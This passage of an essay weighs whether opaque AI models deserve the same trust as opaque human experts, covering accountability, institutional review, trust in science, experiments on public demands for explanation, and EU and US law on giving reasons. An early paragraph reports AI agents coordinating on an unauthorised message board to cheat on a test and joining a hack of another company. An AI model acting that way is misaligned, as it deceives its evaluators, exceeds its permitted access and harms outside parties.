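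People seldom test experts for disastrous behavior because they think they know what an expert would never do. They are usually right, but not always. An official inquiry concluded in 2002 that Harold Shipman, an English family doctor admired by many in his care, had murdered 215 of his patients. His motives were as opaque as the workings of any model, and his patients' familiarity with other human minds did not protect them. Still, murder is a danger people understand, and investigators knew what to look for once they suspected him. Hill worries that a model might do something nobody has thought to look for.

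METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test, and about 700 joined the attack.

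A record of correct answers is weak evidence about the risk of such behaviour, because an agent can attack another company's computers and still complete the task it was given. Hill's concern is therefore strongest for systems that can run programs, send messages and choose their own methods, and much weaker for a model with a narrow range of outputs, such as the hip-fracture detector. The detector gives each X-ray a score, so the worst it can do by itself is give every patient the wrong score. That would be a serious failure, but doctors know in advance what form it would take and can check a sample of the scores against later scans and surgical records.

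## Accountability and trust in persons

A radiologist who misses an obvious cancer may have to explain herself to the patient, to her colleagues and perhaps to a court, and a licensing board can stop her from practising. Nobody can hold a model to account in these ways. As *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* points out, AI systems can keep detailed logs of how they reached a decision, but they cannot bear responsibility for harm. According to Premise 4, there is no relevant difference between the expert and the model, but this difference in accountability looks relevant.

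Accountability means having to justify a decision to others and accept any sanctions for it. It gives people a reason to be careful, exposes mistakes so that someone can correct them, and ensures that someone owes an answer to the person affected. A model can't be accountable, but the company that developed it and the hospital that uses it can. The model's lack of accountability therefore counts against it only where holding the company and hospital accountable can't achieve what holding an expert accountable would.

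### Sanctions as a reason for care

A simple inequality describes the incentive. A person has a financial reason to take a precaution if

c < d × q × L

Here c is the cost of the precaution, d is how much it lowers the chance of a harmful mistake, q is the chance that someone traces a mistake to the expert, and L is what she then loses. Suppose a second look at a scan costs a radiologist $5 worth of time and prevents one missed cancer per 1,000 scans. If patients trace one missed cancer in ten to her, and each traced case costs her $100,000, the right-hand side, dqL, is 0.001 × 0.1 × $100,000, or $10. That is more than the $5 cost, so she gains financially from the second look even if she doesn't care about her patients.

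The same reasoning applies to a developer. Suppose an extra round of tests costs $500,000 and prevents one missed cancer per 10,000 scans. If hospitals use the model on 2 million scans, the tests prevent 200 missed cancers. If patients would have traced one in ten of these to the model, and the developer would have paid $100,000 for each, the tests save the developer $2 million. If patients would have traced only one in a hundred, the tests save $200,000, which is less than they cost.

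Opacity weakens the incentive to be careful if it makes mistakes harder to trace. The developer can blame the hospital for using the model on unsuitable patients, the hospital can blame the developer, and the doctor can say she followed the program. But investigators don't always need to know why a model went wrong to establish that it did. If a hospital stores each scan, its score and the version of the model, those records are better evidence of what happened than a radiologist's memory. Courts and regulators could therefore make developers at least as careful as doctors. Developers would still take most of that care before release, while a radiologist can take more care over a scan that worries her.

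Many hospitals keep a doctor in charge and hold her liable for the final decision. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* warns that clinicians may remain formally responsible while deferring to the system in practice, though it acknowledges that direct evidence from psychiatry is limited. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from a program. Recruiters given an 85% accurate program did worse than those given a 75% accurate one because they put in less effort. People can also trust a program too little. In another experiment, participants who disagreed with a program that was 86% accurate kept their first answer 72% of the time.

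The threat of sanctions may not solve this problem. A doctor who faces sanctions for a mistake has a reason to check the model's output. But if the output is only a number, she may have no better way to check it than to read the scan herself. The hospital then has to give her time to do so, which removes much of the saving that made the model attractive.

### Correcting a system over time

Buijsman argues that even people who care only about results have reason to want explanations. In his view, a model's accuracy on the day a hospital installs it isn't enough, because the quality of decisions also depends on how well people can correct mistakes later.

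Suppose a program ranks patients for scarce places in a rehabilitation clinic and puts a man near the bottom. It may have his age wrong or lack a recent test result. He can correct either error if he can see the data. But suppose the data are right, and the program ranked him low because he had missed several appointments. He missed them because he was caring for his dying wife. He can't object to the program's reasoning unless he knows about it. According to Buijsman, there seems to be no good alternative to an explanation in such cases.

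Developers face a similar difficulty when they try to prevent a mistake from recurring. If they don't know why it happened, they may fix one case and leave the cause in place. An opaque model may therefore improve more slowly, which could outweigh a better starting record. The table compares an opaque model that starts with 80 mistakes a year and makes 5% fewer each year with an explainable one that starts with 100 and makes 20% fewer.

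| Year | Opaque model: mistakes | Explainable model: mistakes | Opaque model: total so far | Explainable model: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 76 | 80 | 156 | 180 |
| 3 | 72 | 64 | 228 | 244 |
| 4 | 69 | 51 | 297 | 295 |

By the end of the fourth year, the explainable model has made fewer mistakes in total. But these rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If explanations let developers remove only 10% of the mistakes each year, the explainable model doesn't catch up until the eleventh year, by which time the hospital will probably have replaced both models.

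Nobody has measured the real rates, and Buijsman admits that hopes for targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking. Developers can mostly change a model's behaviour only by retraining it on different data. Researchers can now alter particular internal features of some networks, but the changes sometimes have unintended effects. People can also find many faults from the pattern of outputs alone. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the moon's shape and colour were enough to explain the error. The auditors of the hip-fracture detector and the researchers who found racial bias in the hospital algorithm also worked mainly from results.

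Evidence on whether explanations help users catch mistakes is mixed. In studies Buijsman reviews, the usual methods of explanation, such as listing the most important factors, improved people's decisions little or not at all. They also did not help people predict what the system would do, so he infers that these methods failed to explain it, not that a real explanation would be useless. An experiment in which a chatbot helped people with reasoning puzzles gives him some support. People who saw only its answers kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped, and explanations seemed to make this less likely. But other researchers have found that almost any explanation makes clinicians more likely to follow a bad recommendation.

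Correcting people is also hard. A supervisor who told the Plymouth doctors to give less weight to family history would have changed little, because most of them barely used it. Radiologists each have to learn from their own mistakes or read about other people's, whereas a developer can send a repaired model to every hospital at once. Developers and hospitals can therefore take over most of the work of finding and correcting errors, and sometimes do it better than a profession does. They are least able to do this when a person objects to the reasoning in his own case.

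### Maclure on institutions

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure (2021) grants that individual minds are limited and partly opaque, but denies that this excuses opaque models. He thinks comparing a mind with a neural network shows an "atomistic bias", because it ignores how much of people's important reasoning happens within institutions. A judge hears both sides and publishes reasons, and a higher court can overturn the decision. Officials' decisions are open to administrative review. These procedures make up for some of what any one person overlooks or conceals, and Maclure sees no equivalent for an algorithm whose workings nobody can explain in ordinary language.

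Maclure bases the demand for explanations on public reason, an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. People in a free society disagree about religion and morality, so those who exercise power over others should justify it with reasons that citizens can accept despite these disagreements. He concludes that organisations that automate decisions should be legally required to show that they can explain and justify any that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. They need not rely on a program that interprets the model, and he considers social and institutional answers more trustworthy in many cases.

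This is a good reply to anyone who argues that an opaque model is acceptable simply because a doctor's brain is opaque too. The fair comparison is between a doctor working within her institutions and a model working within its own. But a hospital can surround a model with institutions too, including audits, second readers and a complaints office. Maclure's difference remains only for institutions that work by examining reasons. An appeal court can find from a judge's written reasons that he misread a statute, but it can't tell from a risk score alone whether a similar mistake produced the score.

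Human institutions also protect people less than their procedures suggest. Fingerprint examiners were subject to a professional board, cross-examination and courts of appeal, but their error rates became known only when researchers tested the examiners, and the tests did not require them to give reasons.

### Da Silva's reply from medical regulation

Michael Da Silva (2023) accepts Maclure's focus on institutions but argues that in medicine it supports the opposite conclusion. He argues that if the demand for public reason requires officials to have good public reasons for allowing a tool, they can meet it by testing the tool thoroughly, without explaining its outputs. A demand that nobody use a tool without knowing how it works would also rule out lithium, which doctors prescribe without that knowledge.

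Medical products already pass through several checks. A new tool usually goes through clinical trials, which ethics boards often have to approve. If it counts as a medical device, a regulator reviews its safety and effectiveness. In a publicly funded system such as Canada's, officials then decide whether to pay for it, often after comparing its costs and benefits with the alternatives'. Doctors who use it must follow professional guidelines, and patients can sue those who fall below the legal standard of care. A court can hold a hospital liable for using a model on patients it had not been validated for, even if nobody knows why the model fails on them.

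Da Silva doesn't claim that these checks are already good enough. Critics often fault regulators for accepting weak evidence, and some AI tools get no review at all. He wants stricter tests before release for models that keep learning, and regular outside audits afterwards. The audits could include explanation methods, but he would not let those methods decide the result. He imagines a tool that has performed well for years in many populations. If an explanation method then suggested that the tool relies on bizarre factors, he would investigate further but keep it in use, since patients would do worse without it. He defends opaque tools mainly where the risk is fairly low.

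His argument works best for tools that resemble drugs. A patient who takes lithium wants to know whether it is likely to help and what harm it might do, and trials can show both. The rehabilitation program differs because it is used to choose between people with competing claims. The regulator can justify allowing it by showing that it ranks patients well overall, but that doesn't justify placing this man below the others.

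Da Silva argues that, in rationing, opaque AI can meet a widely used test of fairness from Norman Daniels and James Sabin. The test requires that decisions be public, that they rest on relevant grounds that those affected could be expected to accept, that people can appeal, and that regulation enforces all of this. These conditions are fairly easy to apply to the choice of program but harder to apply to its individual rankings, because the man at the bottom of the list can't show that a ground is irrelevant if nobody can tell him what it was.

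### Consideration and explanation

Some philosophers argue that people are owed more than a correct result. Among those Buijsman discusses, Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to informed self-advocacy, meaning the ability to present one's own interests and challenge unfair treatment. Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie think defendants should have a chance to speak even when a court doesn't need to hear them to reach the right verdict. Seth Lazar thinks a system with the best possible outcomes could still lack democratic legitimacy, because the people subject to its power would have no control over it.

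The man on the waiting list could say that nobody gave him due consideration. Whoever decided about him, or let a program decide, should have considered each relevant fact about him and given it proper weight. This duty does not create a double standard, because it applies to human judgment too. A consultant who ranked patients after glancing at their files would wrong him in the same way.

If he tells the consultant about his wife, the consultant can ask a question and change her mind, even if she couldn't say afterwards how much his answer had counted. A program with no place to record such a fact can't take it into account.

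But having one's circumstances considered is different from receiving an explanation. A points table that deducted two points for each missed appointment would be completely transparent but would not account for his wife at all. A language model that read his letter might take her into account while remaining opaque. An explanation is mainly evidence that someone considered the right things, and people's explanations are imperfect evidence of this because they tend to exaggerate the influence of less important factors.

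The duty also matters more for some decisions than for others. A patient's circumstances and wishes have little bearing on whether a shadow on her mammogram is a tumour, so she loses little if a model reads the scan instead of a radiologist. But her circumstances and wishes matter a great deal when someone has to recommend a treatment.

A hospital can meet much of this duty by having a doctor with the authority to change the result reconsider the man's case. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* questions whether reasons must always come from the decision-maker. Sometimes people can understand an injustice only by examining habits and social practices the decision-maker was unaware of. Those who insist that decision-makers supply the reasons themselves may therefore be applying a double standard of their own. This is a fair point about diagnosing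 injustice, but investigating a decision from outside does not commit someone to answering for it or putting it right.

Buijsman's solution is to give opaque models a different role. He describes a health insurer whose program automatically pays claims that score highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can discuss it with the employee who rejected it. Another program suggests which tests would help a doctor decide whether a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the doctor can then explain her diagnosis by citing the results. Both designs make use of the model, but any decision that people are likely to contest is made by someone who can explain it.

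The sepsis program still affects the diagnosis, because it influences which evidence the doctor sees. If it fails to suggest an important test, her explanation won't mention the omission, even though it will be sincere and, as far as she knows, complete. Buijsman also concedes that an argument based only on results can't count against an opaque system if it produces better results despite the difficulties of oversight and correction.

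### Whether scientists can trust an opaque system

Scientists depend on work they can't check themselves, and philosophers have asked whether they can depend on AI in the same way. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, distinguishes trust from reliance. A climber relies on her rope and will be disappointed if it breaks, but only a person can betray her trust. On the view Koskinen defends, modern science needs trust as well as reliance, because a researcher has to assume that her colleagues have been honest and careful and have made acceptable choices, for example about which kinds of error to risk.

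1. Scientists often depend on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to check.
2. This dependence is acceptable only if they can trust those colleagues, and they can trust only people who are able to take responsibility for their work.
3. A scientist may use an instrument she doesn't understand as long as someone she can trust understands it and takes responsibility for it.
4. Some AI systems are so complex that nobody can know everything relevant about how they reach their results, including their developers.
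5. For these systems, nobody can take full and informed responsibility, so scientists who use them rely on them blindly.

Koskinen considers whether a scientist and her program could together count as a single agent, with the scientist taking responsibility for both. Some accounts of such extended agents require the human to monitor the program, which nobody can do if its workings are opaque. Andy Clark's account doesn't require this, but without monitoring, the scientist can't answer for everything the agent does.

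Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs trust between people but rejects Koskinen's conclusion. In an earlier exchange, Koskinen had required that someone be able to explain, on request, the criteria behind individual classifications. Peters replies that if this meant giving a full account of what caused their judgments, human scientists couldn't do it, because their minds are opaque too. The standard would then absurdly imply that nobody can trust any scientist.

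Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease. She points to protein deposits in the scan, describes her training and mentions her excellent record. If that is enough, he argues, developers could provide much the same for an opaque model by highlighting the features it used, describing how they trained it and reporting its accuracy. They can check the highlighted features by hiding them to see whether the output changes, or by comparing several explanation methods.

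If an expert cites deposits as a sign of Alzheimer's, a colleague can look at them and dispute whether they are there or whether they indicate the disease. If a program instead highlights part of a scan, the colleague learns which part the model used but may not learn what it found there. Agreement between explanation methods is also weaker evidence when the methods share a flaw, as LIME and some versions of SHAP do by relying on altered inputs.

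The dispute over developers' responsibility depends on what a responsible person has to know. Koskinen accepts that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for their models, but she denies that they can take *informed* responsibility for how the models reach their results. Peters thinks they bear more responsibility than this. He argues that they can answer for whether a model meets scientific standards because they choose the training data, test the model, remove misleading features and retrain it. Some uncertainty remains, as with every conclusion in empirical science, and he suggests that the degree of trust and responsibility should reflect it.

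Peters doesn't think accuracy alone is enough. He wants developers to work with scientists, monitor the model and provide explanations that are reasonably faithful to it, though he admits that current methods may fall well short of this. His reply is compatible with his earlier argument that people regulate themselves by the reasons they give. That argument implies that human minds are more transparent than models, but they can still be too opaque to meet Koskinen's requirement.

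*Of Opaque Oracles* offers a different reply, based on AlphaFold2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Nobody fully understands how it does this, but scientists can test its predictions against shapes that other researchers have found by experiment. The paper argues that scientists therefore need to trust only the people who evaluated the program, and that nobody has to understand everything it learned. This seems right where good tests exist, and it preserves Koskinen's idea that responsible people must stand behind a result. It is a weaker answer to her worry about value choices. The developers of the hip-fracture detector could answer for its alarm level, because they chose it, but training may also have made the detector better at finding some fractures than others without anyone choosing that.

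### Laypeople, experts and machines

A patient is further removed from the evidence than a scientist. Ross modelled reliance on opaque AI on patients' reasonable deference to specialists. Eloïse Boisseau criticises arguments of this kind in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026). According to her summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, she disputes the idea that experts and AI systems, because both are somewhat opaque, are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust from laypeople. In a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also objects to presenting these systems as making decisions or issuing diagnoses.

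Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. Being such a source roughly means that people can have good reason to accept its output. They find Boisseau's objections unsuccessful and suggest that AI may be a new kind of case, one that can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

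The parity argument depends only on the more modest claim that Majszak and Sartori defend. The argument's conclusion is about relying on a model, and a hospital can rely on a thermometer without calling it an expert. Someone who objects to saying that a model "diagnoses" cancer can instead say that its score reliably indicates cancer, without affecting the argument.

A patient who can't follow her doctor's reasoning can still ask questions, get a second opinion and rely on the doctor's licence. Her trust isn't blind, so it doesn't show that blind trust in a model would be reasonable. Anyone who defends the analogy between doctors and models has to show that patients can have similar safeguards when they rely on a model. Warwick Business School suggests one, observing that people trust one another because they can justify themselves and respond to criticism, not because they understand each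 other's neurons. On this view, a model that responded to challenges and corrected itself would be less worrying even if it remained opaque. But its corrections would have to depend on whether the criticism was right, since a model that gives way to every objection is no more trustworthy than one that ignores them all.

Others disagree about how much authority a reliable model has. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice, Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini deny that AI systems can be experts and allow them only weak authority in certain contexts. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, grants that some systems are authorities because they are demonstrably more reliable than their users. But he finds serious problems with the view that users should replace their own reasons with the system's output, including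 the risk of uncritical deference. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Sam Baron's more favourable view that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have sound evidence from its past performance.

Di Nucci (2025), in *Trusting Experts?*, distinguishes being trusted from being worthy of trust. People may fail to trust a deserving expert who lacks formal qualifications, or trust one who is secretly paid by a drug company. He is torn about opaque AI. He thinks people ought to trust its advice if it is consistently reliable, even if they don't understand it. But he also thinks a policy adviser who can't give reasons is of little use, because nobody can defend the advice when others contest it. This second point matters less in a clinic, where a doctor can often verify a model's suggestion with a biopsy, than in politics, where people have to agree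 before they can act.

### Being right and being answerable

Much of this disagreement comes from combining the epistemic question of whether the output is probably right with the moral question of what people who use the model owe those it affects. Buijsman separates the two, saying that his argument concerns whether people may use opaque systems in high-risk settings and that he makes no claim about whether justified belief requires explanations.

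Sanctions and error correction give us reason to believe an expert because they make her more reliable. But her track record already includes their past effects. If a radiologist found 80% of cancers during years when she knew that patients could sue her, the threat of being sued has already contributed to the 80%. Treating her accountability as a further reason to believe her would count it twice. It adds something only where the record doesn't apply, such as when she has no record, when conditions change, or when a case is unlike those she has seen. In such cases, a hospital that monitors its model and is liable for the model's mistakes can provide some of the same assurance.

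The dispute between Koskinen and Peters is also mainly epistemic, since it concerns when scientists may accept a result they can't check. It has a moral side because whether they may accept a colleague's result depends partly on her honesty and choice of risks. Boisseau's dispute with Majszak and Sartori is about whether a layperson has good grounds for believing an AI system's output. Resolving either dispute would not settle what a hospital owes a patient.

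Maclure's argument and the claim to due consideration are moral, so both could succeed even if a model were right more often than any doctor. Da Silva's reply answers a moral question with evidence about accuracy. It shows that regulators can justify allowing many tools they cannot explain, but it does less for someone who wants to challenge a decision about himself. Buijsman's argument about correcting systems over time appeals to results, so it would lose its force if opaque models improved just as quickly, though his concern for people's ability to challenge decisions would remain.

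Premise 4 is therefore more plausible if the parity argument concludes only that people may believe the model's output than if it concludes that a hospital may act on that output without answering to anyone. Even if the rehabilitation program correctly predicted that the man at the bottom of the list would benefit less than the others, he could fairly complain that nobody had listened to him. The hospital could meet that complaint by hearing him out, but if the prediction were wrong, a sympathetic hearing would help him only if the doctor noticed the mistake.

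## How the public and the law treat human and machine opacity

The charge of a double standard includes the factual claim that people demand more explanation from models than from human experts. Experiments on public opinion largely support this claim. Legal duties to explain are less consistent, and in some settings they are heavier for people than for models.

### How much explanation people demand

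In 2013, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to driving a car without its owner's consent and received a six-year sentence. The judge had relied partly on a program that rated Loomis as likely to reoffend. Loomis appealed because the program was a trade secret and he couldn't find out how it had reached its rating. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) begins with his case and asks why people object to opaque programs when judges, recruiters and doctors are often just as hard to understand.

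*Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* describes three initial experiments that tested whether people demand different explanations from humans and algorithms. Each had about 200 participants, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Half read about a decision made by a person, and the other half read about the same decision made by an algorithm. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with three statements. The first two were that the decision-maker should have to explain exactly what information it used and how it weighted that information. The third, that it was fine not to explain, was scored in reverse.

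| Decision | Demand on the person | Demand on the algorithm | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.17 | 5.79 | 0.59 |
| Screening video job interviews | 4.73 | 5.66 | 0.73 |
| Diagnosing disease from scans | 5.43 | 5.77 | 0.36 |

People demanded more of the algorithm in every case, but they also demanded a good deal of the person, with all the averages above 4, the middle of the scale. The gap was smallest, a third of a point, for medical scans, the example that defenders of the parity argument favour. These people were far from content with radiologists who explain nothing, though they may accept it in a real clinic.

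Survey respondents can say they want decisions explained without giving anything up, so Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between explanation and accuracy. Across seven studies with 2,475 participants, people valued AI systems they could understand, especially when the stakes were high or the system was distributing something scarce. But in those same situations, they put accuracy first when they couldn't have both.

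Whether people prefer accuracy or explanation may depend on the kind of decision. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) ran two citizens' juries in England, in which members of the public heard evidence for several days before answering. The jurors preferred accuracy to explanation in two medical cases, stroke diagnosis and matching kidneys to patients. In recruitment and criminal justice, they gave explanation at least as much weight as accuracy. On this evidence, many people would accept Hinton's AI surgeon but still want an explanation if a program rejected them for a job.

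### Why a judge seems easier to understand

Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand less of human decision-makers partly because they believe they already understand how other humans decide. They tested this with a method psychologists use to expose the illusion of explanatory depth, which is the tendency to overestimate how well we understand things. Many people think they know how a zip or a toilet works, but become less confident when someone asks them to explain it step by step.

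In each of three experiments, about 400 people read about either a person or an algorithm making one of the decisions above. Some immediately rated how well they understood the decision process on a scale from 1 to 7. Others had to explain the process in detail before rating their understanding, writing "GAP" wherever they could not explain it.

| Decision-maker | Understanding without explaining first | Understanding after explaining |
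|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm screening interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Without the task, people felt they understood the human better by 1.4 to 1.8 points. The task reduced this gap by about a point in each experiment, leaving 0.2 points for the judge, 0.3 for the radiologist and 0.8 for the recruiter. The effect accounted for little of the variation in people's answers (a partial η² of 0.02 or 0.03) because individuals differed a lot within each group.

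Bonezzi and colleagues propose projection as the explanation. To work out how a judge assesses a defendant, people imagine how they would do it and assume the judge does much the same. They are less inclined to assume this about an algorithm because it seems less like them.

If people judge how well they understand a human judge by how well they think they understand their own judgment, changing the latter should change the former. In an experiment with 400 people, researchers told some that predicting reoffending was easy and that ordinary people were good at it, and told the others that it was very difficult and that ordinary people were bad at it. In the first group, having to explain the process lowered people's rated understanding of the judge by 1.38 points and of the algorithm by 0.72. In the second group, the drops were 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference that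 could be due to chance. The correlation between people's understanding of themselves and of the decision-maker was 0.76 for the judge and 0.48 for the algorithm.

A further experiment with 400 people weakened the sense of similarity instead. Some participants wrote about how they fundamentally differed from a radiologist or an algorithm before rating their understanding of it. Among people who didn't do this exercise, having to explain the process lowered ratings of their own understanding of the radiologist by 1.06 points. The drop was only 0.36 points among those who did, because they had claimed less understanding to begin with. The exercise made no clear difference for the algorithm.

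In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge report five experiments with 2,699 people. Participants overestimated how well they understood medical decisions made by humans. This led them to think they understood a human provider's decisions better than an algorithm's, which contributed to their reluctance to use medical AI.

"Illusion" may be too strong for what these experiments found. They measured how well people felt they understood a decision-maker, not whether they could predict its decisions. A chess master can understand chess even if she can't explain why a move came to mind. Similarly, someone might have a fair idea of which defendants a judge will release but struggle to describe the judge's reasoning. A stricter test would ask people to predict real decisions by judges and algorithms, then compare their accuracy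 with their confidence.

The feeling of understanding also explains only part of people's trust. In another experiment, 300 people imagined that a recruiter or an algorithm had rejected their job application. They rated their trust in the decision at 4.05 for the recruiter and 2.88 for the algorithm. In the researchers' statistical model, people's sense of understanding accounted for about 0.44 points of this difference, a little over a third. Projection can also reduce trust in people. Bonezzi and colleagues point out that someone who knows he would favour applicants like himself may expect a recruiter to do the same, and so may trust the algorithm more.

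### What a biased origin would show

Suppose a man fears flying more than driving because plane crashes get more news coverage, so he demands that airlines publish their safety inspections. The news coverage explains his demand, but publishing the inspections could still be a good idea, and an engineer who has never feared flying might support it.

If people wanted explanations from models only because they project their own thinking onto human experts and so believe they understand them, exposing that projection would undermine the demand. But a patient might also want an explanation so that he can correct a mistake in his file, or because nobody can easily guess where the model will fail. He could have either reason without believing that he understands his doctor's mind. Projection may even be a fairly good guide to other people, to the extent that they really do resemble one another and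 make similar mistakes.

The experiments also don't particularly support relaxing the demands on algorithms. After trying to explain the decisions, people rated their understanding of both the algorithm and the judge as low, though they had initially thought they understood the judge better. Someone could reasonably respond by asking judges and recruiters for more explanation.

Bonezzi and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that it may harm society to demand more transparency from algorithms than from less accurate humans whom people only think they understand. The Psychologist replies that a lot depends on whether the algorithms really are more accurate, and that clear evidence of this in hiring, healthcare and punishment would do more to win over a sceptical public.

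Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they believed an explanation was available, even if they never read it. This could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A legal right to an explanation could therefore reassure many people who never use it.

### European rights when a program decides

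The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats automated decisions differently from human ones. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give her own point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

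In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this information must include. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at that rating.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to produce the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow it. The Court suggested that the company could tell her how far changes in her personal data would have changed the result. Zerilli and colleagues recommend a similar explanation for a car insurer's customer. A company that claims the information is a trade secret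 must show it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's.

The owner of an opaque network can meet much of this demand by changing a customer's income or address and seeing what happens to the score. The explanation must also describe what the company actually did, which is a harder requirement to meet. A bank that cited only a customer's income, when her sex had also counted against her, would probably not meet it.

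A customer turned down by a bank clerk can ask for the data the bank holds about her, but Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives her no right to the clerk's reasoning. Companies therefore have an incentive to put a person at the end of an automated process. The EU Court of Justice limited this incentive in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so the customer keeps her rights even when the final decision is made by a clerk who almost always follows the score.

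Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision. When an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system, anyone significantly and adversely affected can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public services such as healthcare. It is the closest provision in EU law to the duty Maclure proposed.

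It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. The Act originally applied both Article 86 and the main rules on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed those rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk were also postponed, so people probably can't claim much under Article 86 before December 2027.

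The man a program ranked near the bottom of the list for a rehabilitation clinic could probably use Article 86, at least if the program decided who was eligible for a public service. A woman whose mammogram was read by a program probably could not, because such a program is regulated mainly as a medical device, which puts it outside Annex III. If a radiologist makes up her own mind about the scan, the decision also falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. EU law therefore does not give the patient a specific right to an explanation of the model in this case, which is the example that dominates the debate.

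### Reasons from officials, judges and juries

Bonezzi and colleagues write that judges, recruiters and physicians do not have to explain how they make decisions. This is roughly right for recruiters but wrong for judges and many officials. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires federal agencies to state their grounds briefly when they deny a written request. English law has no general duty to give reasons, although fairness or a particular statute often creates one.

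A US federal judge must state in open court the reasons for a sentence. The European Court of Human Rights treats reasoned judgments as part of a fair trial, though a judge need not answer every argument in detail. Judges who use a risk-assessment program still have this duty. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the defendant's appeal but ruled that a judge who considers a risk score must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

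These duties mostly concern whether the stated reasons justify the decision. Courts seldom investigate whether those reasons moved the official, and US courts normally refuse to question officials about their thinking without a strong sign of bad faith. The Supreme Court made a rare exception in 2019. The Commerce Secretary had said he wanted to ask about citizenship in the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the justices found that this explanation did not match the evidence of how he had decided, and sent the matter back to his department. The Court of Justice's demand in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is stricter because it routinely requires the company to describe what it did with the data.

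Juries are the clearest case of opacity that the law protects. An American jury can convict someone of murder without giving a reason, and Rule 606(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents jurors from testifying about their deliberations to challenge the verdict. The Supreme Court created an exception for racial bias in 2017. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the committee considered adding this exception to the rule's text but decided against it.

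Juries can convict people without giving reasons, but probably no legislature would let a program do so. Defenders of juries can cite differences other than transparency, such as the need for twelve people to agree and the value of judgment by fellow citizens. Still, anyone who claims that the law never accepts an unexplained decision in a serious matter has to account for juries.

### What a doctor must tell a patient

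Doctors must explain some things to patients to get their informed consent before treatment. The UK Supreme Court set out this duty in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not mention the risk. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. The Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

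Some American states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, while others use an older test based on what a reasonable doctor would disclose. The American Medical Association's ethical code tells doctors to discuss the diagnosis, the purpose of the treatment, and the risks and benefits of the options, including no treatment.

Consent law entitles a patient who wants to keep her voice to hear how surgery and radiotherapy would each affect her speech, but not how the radiologist recognised her tumour. Her doctor owes her the same information about treatment if a program read the scan. Whether the doctor must also mention the program is less settled. Under the *Montgomery* test, it could depend on whether the program creates a risk the patient would care about, for instance because nobody has tested it on people like her.

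The law on consent therefore gives explanationists and defenders of opaque models less support than it might seem to. It doesn't prove that doctors owe patients an account of their reasoning, or that they owe them no explanation at all.

### Experts and machines in American courts

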